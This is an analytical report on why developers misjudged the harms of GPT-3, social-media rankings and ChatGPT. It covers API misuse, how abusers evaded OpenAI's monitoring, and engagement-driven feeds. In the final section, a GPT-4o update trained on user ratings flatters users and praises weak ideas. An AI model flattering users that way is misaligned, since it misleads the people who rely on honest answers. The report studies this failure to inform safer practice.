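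In March 2022, OpenAI reported that in its first two years of running the API it had stopped hundreds of people or groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes ranged well beyond disinformation and included spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI acknowledged that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse, and had anticipated others but underestimated how common they would be. Its rules and detection systems had at first focused on the risks its research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model that wrote computer code.

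OpenAI had listed spam as a possible misuse since 2019, and the API's terms banned it from the start, so the company was surprised mainly by spam's share of the misuse. OpenAI could not have measured that share before it had customers, but it could have made a better guess by looking at existing email spam, which was widely known by 2020 for selling pills. Racist role play also had a precedent in Tay, which OpenAI's own researchers had written about. Both examples suggest that the forecasters gave the most alarming misuse too much weight relative to the most ordinary.

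OpenAI's precautions weaken this finding because they affected what the company found. It reviewed applications before they went live and looked hardest at risky ones, so anyone planning political propaganda had reason to go elsewhere. Influence operations would therefore look rarer than demand for them warranted. The detection systems had the opposite bias because they targeted political content and were more likely to miss everything else, yet the medical spam still stood out. OpenAI published no counts, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the two biases offset each other.

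### Why limits on length failed

OpenAI expected propagandists to use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles. People had written these by hand in earlier influence operations, and automating this would remove the most laborious part of the work. As one safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could return, assuming that this would hinder propagandists without affecting most legitimate uses.

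The cap on output length also ruled out honest applications that needed long text. OpenAI ran a pilot study with a small number of customers to test whether it could safely allow longer outputs, and found that the restrictions had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short texts might be the greater risk, because people could use them to amplify a misleading story or make it look popular.

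In hindsight, a cap on output length could do little because harmful text can be short. An advertisement for a fake cure fits in a few lines, as does a racist remark in a role-play. Someone who wants a long article can ask for it a few paragraphs at a time. The cap was based on the idea that attackers would want long texts, and it could work only against those who did. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, tested GPT-3 on disinformation tasks and found a similar pattern. The model was most useful for extreme content and headlines, and performed less clearly well when it had to write a longer story without human help.

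The pilot is thin evidence, however. OpenAI gave no figures for it, and customers who were chosen for a trial and know the company is watching probably include few propagandists. The pilot shows that the cap did not reduce violations among ordinary customers, but not how a determined influence operation, the threat the cap was meant to address, would have responded. OpenAI had good reason to drop a restriction with known drawbacks and no visible benefit, but much less reason to conclude that long texts were harmless.

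### Why the benchmarks missed it

OpenAI also tested its models on academic benchmarks, but these gave little warning of the misuse it met. Researchers seldom design such benchmarks to guide product releases. Some measured one narrow thing, such as whether a model associates certain jobs with men. In one such test, from the GPT-3 paper, the model completed phrases like "The detective was a" and leaned towards a male word for 83% of 388 occupations. The result is useful, but it could not help OpenAI foresee that a customer might want to advertise a miracle cure. Other benchmarks were too broad and grouped every kind of offensive text as "toxicity".

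Format was also a problem, because many benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, whereas people misused GPT-3 by having it write text. The prompts did not resemble what customers typed, and the tests did not consider who was using the text or for what purpose. They also omitted some behaviour that mattered in practice, such as whether the model obeyed a safety instruction in its prompt. They did not cover erotic content. OpenAI had found that it was correlated with misuse, but a researcher without access to the API's traffic would have had no particular reason to include it.

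OpenAI responded by building classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It used them to find violations and to clean its training data more thoroughly than before. The company admitted that it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered its training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. When OpenAI opened the API to more developers, it banned adult content altogether because it could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

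### What the threat reports found

Since February 2024, OpenAI has published regular reports on the accounts it bans for malicious use, which allow a rough check on the old forecasts. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covered ten cases, including a suspected job scam from Cambodia, comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. By the October 2025 edition, the reports had covered more than 40 networks in total. The people behind them had often added AI to work they were already doing. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive abilities, though this finding applies only to the models and accounts of that time.

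OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. The figure is convenient for OpenAI, and it compares how often people did each without measuring the good or harm that resulted. One romance scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month.

That report also has the best evidence on why propaganda with AI has achieved less than people feared. A user in a network linked to Rybar, a Russian media operation, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers received 57. The tweets came from the same prompt, so the quality of the writing can hardly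 explain the gap. In 2019 OpenAI had worried that language models would make misleading text easier to produce. They did, but propaganda had not been limited by a shortage of text. An operation also needs an audience, which a language model does not supply.

The largest public test of the propaganda forecast came in 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections. In the World Economic Forum's annual survey that January, experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. In December Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 election deepfakes (realistic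 fake images, audio or video) and found that half were not meant to deceive. The makers of the others could have produced something similar cheaply without AI.

These findings are strong evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would swamp the 2024 elections. They are weaker evidence about written text, because a fact-checker who rates a false post usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

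### What a lack of detected misuse can prove

A developer who looks for misuse and finds none learns more if the search was likely to catch it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain group is misusing a model. If monitoring would catch the misuse 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower the analyst's estimate to about 9%. If monitoring would catch it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

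OpenAI's forum monitoring in 2019 was probably quite likely to detect misuse by amateurs, who like to boast, but unlikely to detect misuse by intelligence agencies, which don't discuss their plans on public message boards. Seeing no sign of misuse on the forums was therefore a good reason for OpenAI to revise its view of the risk from amateurs, but almost no reason to revise its view of the risk from intelligence agencies. After OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, it also had no usage records to examine, because people ran the model on their own machines.

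An API gives the developer those records, but misuse can still go unnoticed. OODA Loop describes a program called AkiraBot that used an OpenAI model to write a unique message for each website it targeted, so that spam filters would not recognise the messages. It reached 80,000 sites over four months. OpenAI had predicted much the same misuse in 2019 but did not notice it on its own servers. It closed the account only after SentinelOne, an outside security firm, reported the activity.

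People also adapt when they know a developer is watching. Some operations that OpenAI uncovered in 2025 removed long dashes from their text because readers had come to see them as a sign of AI. Others asked only for things that looked innocent on their own, such as a translation or a small piece of code, or split the work among several companies' models so that no single developer saw all of it.

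In October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. A few weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of the operation's size from other reports the user wanted help writing, which described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local machines. OpenAI found matching posts online, most of which had almost no views.

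## Recommender systems: how people adapted to what the ranking rewarded

Much of the trouble with recommender systems came from people who used them roughly as intended, unlike Tay's trolls and GPT-3's spammers, who set out to abuse a system. News sites, political parties and video makers worked out which posts the software showed most widely, then made more like them. Some of the people who built these systems at Facebook and Twitter later said they hadn't expected this.

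### How a ranking changes what people post

Facebook, YouTube and X (Twitter's name since 2023) all hold far more posts than anyone could look at. A recommender system typically decides what to show in a loop:

1. It predicts how likely each user is to act on each post, for example by liking it, commenting on it or watching it to the end.
2. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the developer has chosen for that action, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. If a comment has a weight of 30 and a like has a weight of 1, a post with a 10% chance of a comment and a 20% chance of a like scores 0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2.
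3. Publishers look at which of their posts did well. They rarely know the weights, but they can see their own figures and make more of whatever worked.
4. The pool of available posts changes. The system now ranks different material, learns from users' reactions to it, and returns to the first step.

An engagement metric (a count of user actions such as clicks, comments or watch time) is a reward as well as a measurement. So are the user ratings that developers use to train language models.

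Developers usually test a new ranking with an A/B test, which covers the first two steps well but the last one hardly at all. Suppose a developer gives a new ranking to 1% of users for two weeks, and an angry post reaches three times as many people as a calm one among those users but only 80% as many among the other 99%. A publisher that switched from calm posts to angry ones during the test would keep about 82% of its audience (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 3), so it has no reason to switch, even if it heard about the test. With these invented numbers, switching increases a publisher's audience only once the new ranking reaches about 9% of users, and triples it at full launch.

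The test measures how people respond when the same posts appear in a different order, but it can't show what publishers will write once the order has changed for everyone. Keeping a small group on the old ranking after the launch doesn't solve this, because that group's feeds are drawn from the same, now angrier, posts. If both groups' feeds get worse by the same amount, the comparison will show no difference.

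A better test would be to launch the new ranking in a single country whose publishers write mainly for domestic readers, then compare their posts with those of publishers elsewhere. That takes months, and events in the country could distort the result, but it gives publishers a reason to adapt during the test.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the service's main stream of posts, would favour interactions with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other. He presented the change as a sacrifice, writing that he expected time on Facebook and "some measures of engagement" to go down.

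The company had another motive, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, reported from a large collection of internal documents that likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. People had also been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook's teams never fully worked out the cause, though they came to suspect professional video was part of it.

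The two aims are compatible up to a point. One employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. But the aims conflict when a post attracts comments because it has started a fight.

Facebook measured its success in points. A like earned 1 point, a reaction (an emoji such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether friends, group members or strangers were interacting. This illustration applies the basic points to two invented posts:

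| Action | Points each | Family photo: number | Family photo: points | Insult to a politician: number | Insult to a politician: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 300 | 300 | 40 | 40 |
| Reaction | 5 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 5 | 150 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Total | | 325 | 550 | 160 | 2,140 |

The insult gets half as many responses as the photo but almost four times as many points. If every action had counted equally, the photo would have scored higher. The multipliers presumably helped posts among friends, but the photo would need a multiplier of nearly four to match the insult. A comment also earns the same basic points whether the commenter is congratulating someone or shouting at them.

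In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about a BuzzFeed article that had done well. The article, about things that white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If a tenth of those comments were classed as significant, they would have counted as much as 48,000 likes in Facebook's new ranking. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to dislike the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year, but publishers don't often complain about articles that do well.

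During the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly, and many said their feeds had got worse. But the ranking change had worked by its own points system, and the engagement figures looked better. In tests that August, people were spending less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Staff also found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful.

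Political parties told Facebook how they had adapted to a change in its ranking algorithm. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on the platform.

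This is good evidence of the third step in the loop, because parties gain little by admitting that they have become nastier. It is poor evidence of how much posts changed overall, because the 80% was one team's estimate of its own output, and it is easier for a party to blame Facebook than itself. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months, but the period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier under any ranking. Not every combative publisher benefited, either. Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018.

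#### The proposed fixes

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), a part of the ranking that promoted a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of shares would comment on it or share it again. Reducing its influence on civic and health posts cut the spread of false material in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

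Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the fix to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. She told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had meant MSI to represent users' well-being, but by then it was using the metric to decide how much to do about a harm that MSI had helped to cause.

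In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the company now thought the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Facebook had raised its assessment of the risk for one category of content, more than three years after the launch.

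In Facebook's defence, Backstrom said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company employed a team to find and reduce the damage. That is true, but Stepanov worked in the part of the company that did this, and Zuckerberg refused to apply her fix broadly if it reduced engagement. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a change in ranking was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. His answer does not refute the narrower claim Facebook's data scientists had made, that the ranking had unhealthy effects on politics and news within Facebook.

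Before the launch, the lesson is best labelled *not sought*. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. Facebook could have tried the ranking in one country first, even if nobody could have calculated the result. By 2020 it was limiting downstream MSI in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, so it could evidently vary the ranking by country. From summer 2018, the lesson was mostly *not heeded*. Facebook had the surveys, the memos and the parties' complaints, but it acted on them for civic and health posts well before it did for politics in general.

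### The retweet button

Eight days after the American election of November 2012, Facebook added a share button to its mobile app. Facebook modelled the button on Twitter's retweet, which had helped draw journalists and politicians to Twitter.

Chris Wetherell led the team that built the retweet button in 2009. Users were already passing on each other's tweets by pasting the text into a new message and typing "RT" with the original author's name. The button reduced this to a click. Wetherell told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that he had hoped it would help people from underrepresented communities to be heard. He recalled conversations about how fast information would help in earthquakes and other emergencies. He said that the question of what people were sharing "almost never came up".

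In 2014, Wetherell's saved Twitter search for "journalism" began to fill with the phrase "ethics in game journalism". This was a slogan of Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. He watched participants use retweets to coordinate attacks and spread false stories about a target faster than she could answer them. The technologist Andy Baio collected 316,669 Gamergate tweets from 72 hours and found that about 69% were retweets. The campaign relied heavily on retweets, but without the share for ordinary topics, we can't tell whether harassers relied on them more than other users did.

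When Wetherell raised his concerns with a few engineers who worked in social media, one told him, "This is not something we need to think about." He said it had dawned on him that this might be "how people behave", rather than a small group behaving abnormally. By 2019 he was comparing the button to handing a loaded weapon to a four-year-old.

He did not want to abolish the retweet button, however. Without retweets, he argued, people could pay users with large followings to spread their messages, which would give those users disproportionate power. He suggested that platforms take the button away from groups of people who regularly amplify abusive posts. Another possible remedy was to cap how often people could retweet something. WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, had similarly limited forwards to five recipients at a time and reported a significant fall in forwarded messages, though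 it did not say how much of the fall came from harmful ones.

Wetherell's former colleagues disagreed about what to fix. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, thought that asking people to add a comment to a retweet might make them think first. Jason Goldman, who was head of product when Twitter built the retweet button, thought retweets with comments were the biggest problem, because people used them to ridicule others in front of their own followers. Both ideas are plausible, and Twitter could have tested them.

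Twitter's team almost never asked what people were retweeting, though it could have found out. Before the retweet button arrived in 2009, manual retweets all carried the letters "RT", so the team could have collected a few thousand and read them. It would have learned what people already liked to pass on, and perhaps found some pile-ons among the posts about earthquakes. This sample would have understated the later problem, since copying and pasting took effort and gave people a moment to reconsider. Gamergate also involved organised groups who had years to learn how to use the button. The team didn't look for the early evidence, but some of what Wetherell saw in 2014 was probably unobtainable in 2009.

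### YouTube's changing targets

YouTube also had trouble with people who learned what its ranking rewarded, and it changed the ranking's target several times. According to YouTube's account of its recommender's history, the company learned in 2011 that a click did not mean someone had watched a video. A fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on two promising titles and each time find a man in his bedroom talking about the match, but both clicks would count as successes. This gave anyone who wanted more views a reason to work on the title and thumbnail, whatever the video contained.

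In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it thought the remaining views were worth more to people. This compares well with Facebook's reluctance to give up comments as a ranking signal, although YouTube also had a business interest in keeping people watching because it sells advertising.

Watch time was also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos and regret it. YouTube began asking users to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people fill in surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checked it against real ratings held out of training. The ratings measure something closer to what the developer wants to know, but a viewer can be satisfied with a false video, and YouTube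 acknowledged that people might give high marks to claims that the Earth is flat.

By 2019, YouTube had concluded that viewers' satisfaction was not enough to decide what to recommend on some subjects. In January of that year, it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or making false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content, and began with a small set of videos in the United States. The videos stayed on the site and people could still find them by searching. Subscribers to a channel might also still see its videos recommended.

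YouTube asked outside evaluators to identify borderline material by rating videos under published guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each video. It used medical doctors and other certified experts for some subjects. It then used models trained on these judgements to assess the rest of the site. As a result, a video can lose its place in the ranking no matter how many people want to watch it.

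In December 2019, YouTube reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* that people in the United States were spending 70% less time watching borderline content and harmful misinformation recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure compares the average for 17 September to 14 October 2019 with January, when the company started to act. It excludes viewing through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites, so total viewing of these videos may have fallen much less. YouTube also decided what counted as borderline and did the measuring, and it could have done either in a way that favoured itself, though the fall is too large to dismiss as noise.

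YouTube later denied that borderline content was especially engaging. It reported that flat-Earth videos got far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth was round, and that demoting tabloid-style material had raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. The second finding is more persuasive because it compares watch time with and without the demotion. If it holds generally, the company had less to lose from such changes than critics assumed. But an average across all viewers can hide a small group that watches a great deal of borderline content. The company's own surveys found that these videos did satisfy a very small portion of viewers, and a recommender is good at finding those people.

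### What experiments on feeds have found

Researchers have randomly assigned users to different feeds to try to measure how much a ranking changes the people who read what it selects. Regrets, leaked memos and party officials' estimates can't show the size of that effect.

The best-known attempt to test the effect of Facebook's ranking on political views took place with Meta, Facebook's owner, during the 2020 American election, and the results appeared in 2023. According to Bocconi University's summary, replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. This counts against the popular idea that the ranking was maintaining people's opinions from day to day, and that they would calm down if someone switched it off.

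Finding little change after removing a feed's ranking doesn't show that the ranking never had an effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that such studies could not determine whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views. Most Facebook users in 2020 had been reading a ranked feed for years. If ranking has a lasting influence, turning it off may change very little.

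For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited 4,965 active users of X in the United States in summer 2023 and randomly assigned them to the ranked "For you" feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. This switched the algorithm on for some people who had been using the chronological feed and off for some who had been using the ranked one. The researchers could do this without the company's cooperation because X let users choose between the two feeds.

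In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party's supporters.

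Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change, because users, like publishers, had adapted to the ranking. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

The X study shows that an experiment which only switches a ranking off may miss an effect that switching it on would reveal. This is a plausible explanation for the earlier null result on Facebook, but only by analogy, because Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners and rankings, and people used them for different things. The X study can't establish that Facebook's feed once changed its users' opinions.

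*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a third experiment, which studied 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. As each participant's feed loaded, a browser extension changed which posts appeared near the top, so the researchers did not need X's permission. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes such as support for political violence. One group saw more of these posts and another saw fewer. Chenyan Jia, a member of the team quoted by Northeastern University, stressed that they removed nothing and only changed the order.

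Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw more hostile posts became about 2 points colder, and those who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer, with no detectable difference between the two parties' supporters. According to The Decoder, the researchers compared this small shift to the change that normally takes about three years in the United States. The final survey came straight after the ten days, so the study didn't measure whether the effect built up over longer periods or quickly wore off.

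Piccardi and colleagues' finding gives some support to the Facebook staff who worried about angry posts, because it suggests that moving hostile material up or down a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. There is less support for more dramatic claims, such as that Facebook or Twitter tore American society apart, because experiments find effects of a few points, or none.

The experiments also share the weakness of the A/B test. Even 5,000 participants are a tiny part of X's audience, too few for politicians to change their posts in response. The results therefore show how a ranking affects readers when publishers don't adapt to it, and they don't test the Polish party's account, which was about publishers. An ideal study would change the ranking for a whole country and track both what people post and how those posts affect readers, but only the platform could run it.

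### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

US courts have dealt with a different consequence of designing for engagement: children who can't stop using the product. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman known publicly as Kaley. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and testified that she became depressed and developed a distorted view of her body. Jurors found by 10 votes to 2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026).

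A jury awarded $6 million in damages against Meta and YouTube in a trial over addiction. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) lists $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The sum is trivial for either company, but the case was a test for about 2,000 others.

Kaley's lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes one from Meta: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents are strong evidence that Meta wanted very young users and knew it had some, but they don't show how Instagram affected those users'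 mental health. Mark Lanier, Kaley's lead lawyer, told the jury that internal documents showed senior officials at Meta and Google knew their products were harming young people.

Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. Late-night viewing, which YouTube itself described, is one example of people doing so. The companies also argued that no scientific proof linked social media to mental illness. They pointed to records of abuse in Kaley's home and to notes in which her therapist never named social media as a cause. Google added that YouTube was a streaming platform and "not a social media site".

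The jury had to decide only whether her compulsive use was a substantial factor in her problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress, not whether the companies had created those problems. Its verdict, reached after five weeks of evidence, was about one person and can't show how often such harm occurs among the many millions of teenagers who use these products.

Meta and YouTube are both appealing, after the trial judge refused them a new trial in early June. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A likely issue is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers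 avoided it by attacking design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The distinction is not clean, because endless scrolling depends on having posts to scroll through. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the companies had strong grounds for appeal and that courts might reduce or overturn the verdicts.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect children from sexual predators. In August the judge in that case added $567 million. He also ordered warnings on the platforms and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 in the state, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

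Meta then settled a much larger case on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in California. It agreed to pay a large group of states up to $17 billion over ten years, slightly more than its profit in the previous quarter. Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former employee, that internal studies had found young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted publicly. If he was right, Meta sought this evidence and then ignored it. Meta denied the states' allegations, so it has agreed to change its practices without changing its stated view of the risk.

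Some of the terms change what the product rewards. Meta must stop showing how many likes and reactions minors' posts receive, and must offer minors a feed without algorithmic personalisation. It must also set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 that only a parent can lift. EPIC, a privacy group, called the commitments an improvement but objected that many overlapped with state laws and with controls Meta already claimed to offer.

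The choice of feed may matter less than the time limit, because teenagers have to ask for the chronological feed unless their parents make it the default, which the settlement allows. At the trial, the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly praising a feature, "Take a Break", that very few teenagers had used.

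## How training on user approval made ChatGPT flatter its users

A language model's developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more common, whereas publishers on Facebook had to guess what its ranking rewarded and change their posts themselves. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight in scoring ChatGPT's answers, and the resulting GPT-4o update praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

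### How OpenAI trained the update

In the year after it put GPT-4o into ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model. For each one, OpenAI took a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it in two more stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers, and OpenAI scored them and trained the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. These scores, called reward signals, measured several things, including whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it.

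The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the update's other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish the signals' weights or explain what the main signal measured.

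As a hypothetical example, suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The two tie when *w* is one third, and the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above that.

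| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Training makes candid answers more common when the weight on user approval is below one third, and flattering answers more common when it is above. The candid answer always scores higher on the main signal, but a developer could leave that signal unchanged and still end up with a model that flatters users.

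The table also suggests why testing changes one at a time can mislead. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them in a single model. If two adjustments each shift 20% of the weight towards what users like, the candid answer still scores higher with either one alone, but the flattering answer scores higher with both. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial individually. But it also tested the combined model before launch, so it had another chance to catch the fault.

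One of the other changes concerned memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with a user. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Adding a long analytical text on other subjects lowered it slightly, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The profiles described invented people, but the result makes memory a plausible contributor to ChatGPT's flattery in April.

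### From the A/B test to the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. By their account, engineers built many versions of the April update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some users. They preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

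HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's own account is similar. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The company had researchers working on related problems, but its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so its only contrary evidence was the testers' impressions. It considered withholding the update because of those impressions, but launched it because the users in the trial had responded well.

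OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Some users complained right away. The company watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was behaving unacceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with a user's messages, to reduce the flattery quickly. It began the rollback on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published that week, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

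The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that the average user disliked HH, and the A/B test suggests that the average user liked it. OpenAI withdrew an update that was doing well on the company's own measures, a substantial change of mind about how far to trust those measures.

The two accounts differ on how clearly testers warned OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because a vague warning that the model "feels slightly off" is easier to overrule than a warning that it flatters people. OpenAI had an interest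 in remembering the warning as vague, while the employees spoke after the problem had become notorious, when it was easy to remember having spotted it.

ChatGPT was still sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI had restored GG, a version from late March that was one of "the last couple of" updates Altman had complained were sycophantic. It kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default for months, including for some users in distress who talked to it for hours a day.

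### What researchers had already published

Researchers had expected this kind of fault for years. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that training models on human approval could produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a test for it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. A user briefly describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports in politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The score is the share of answers that match the user's beliefs.

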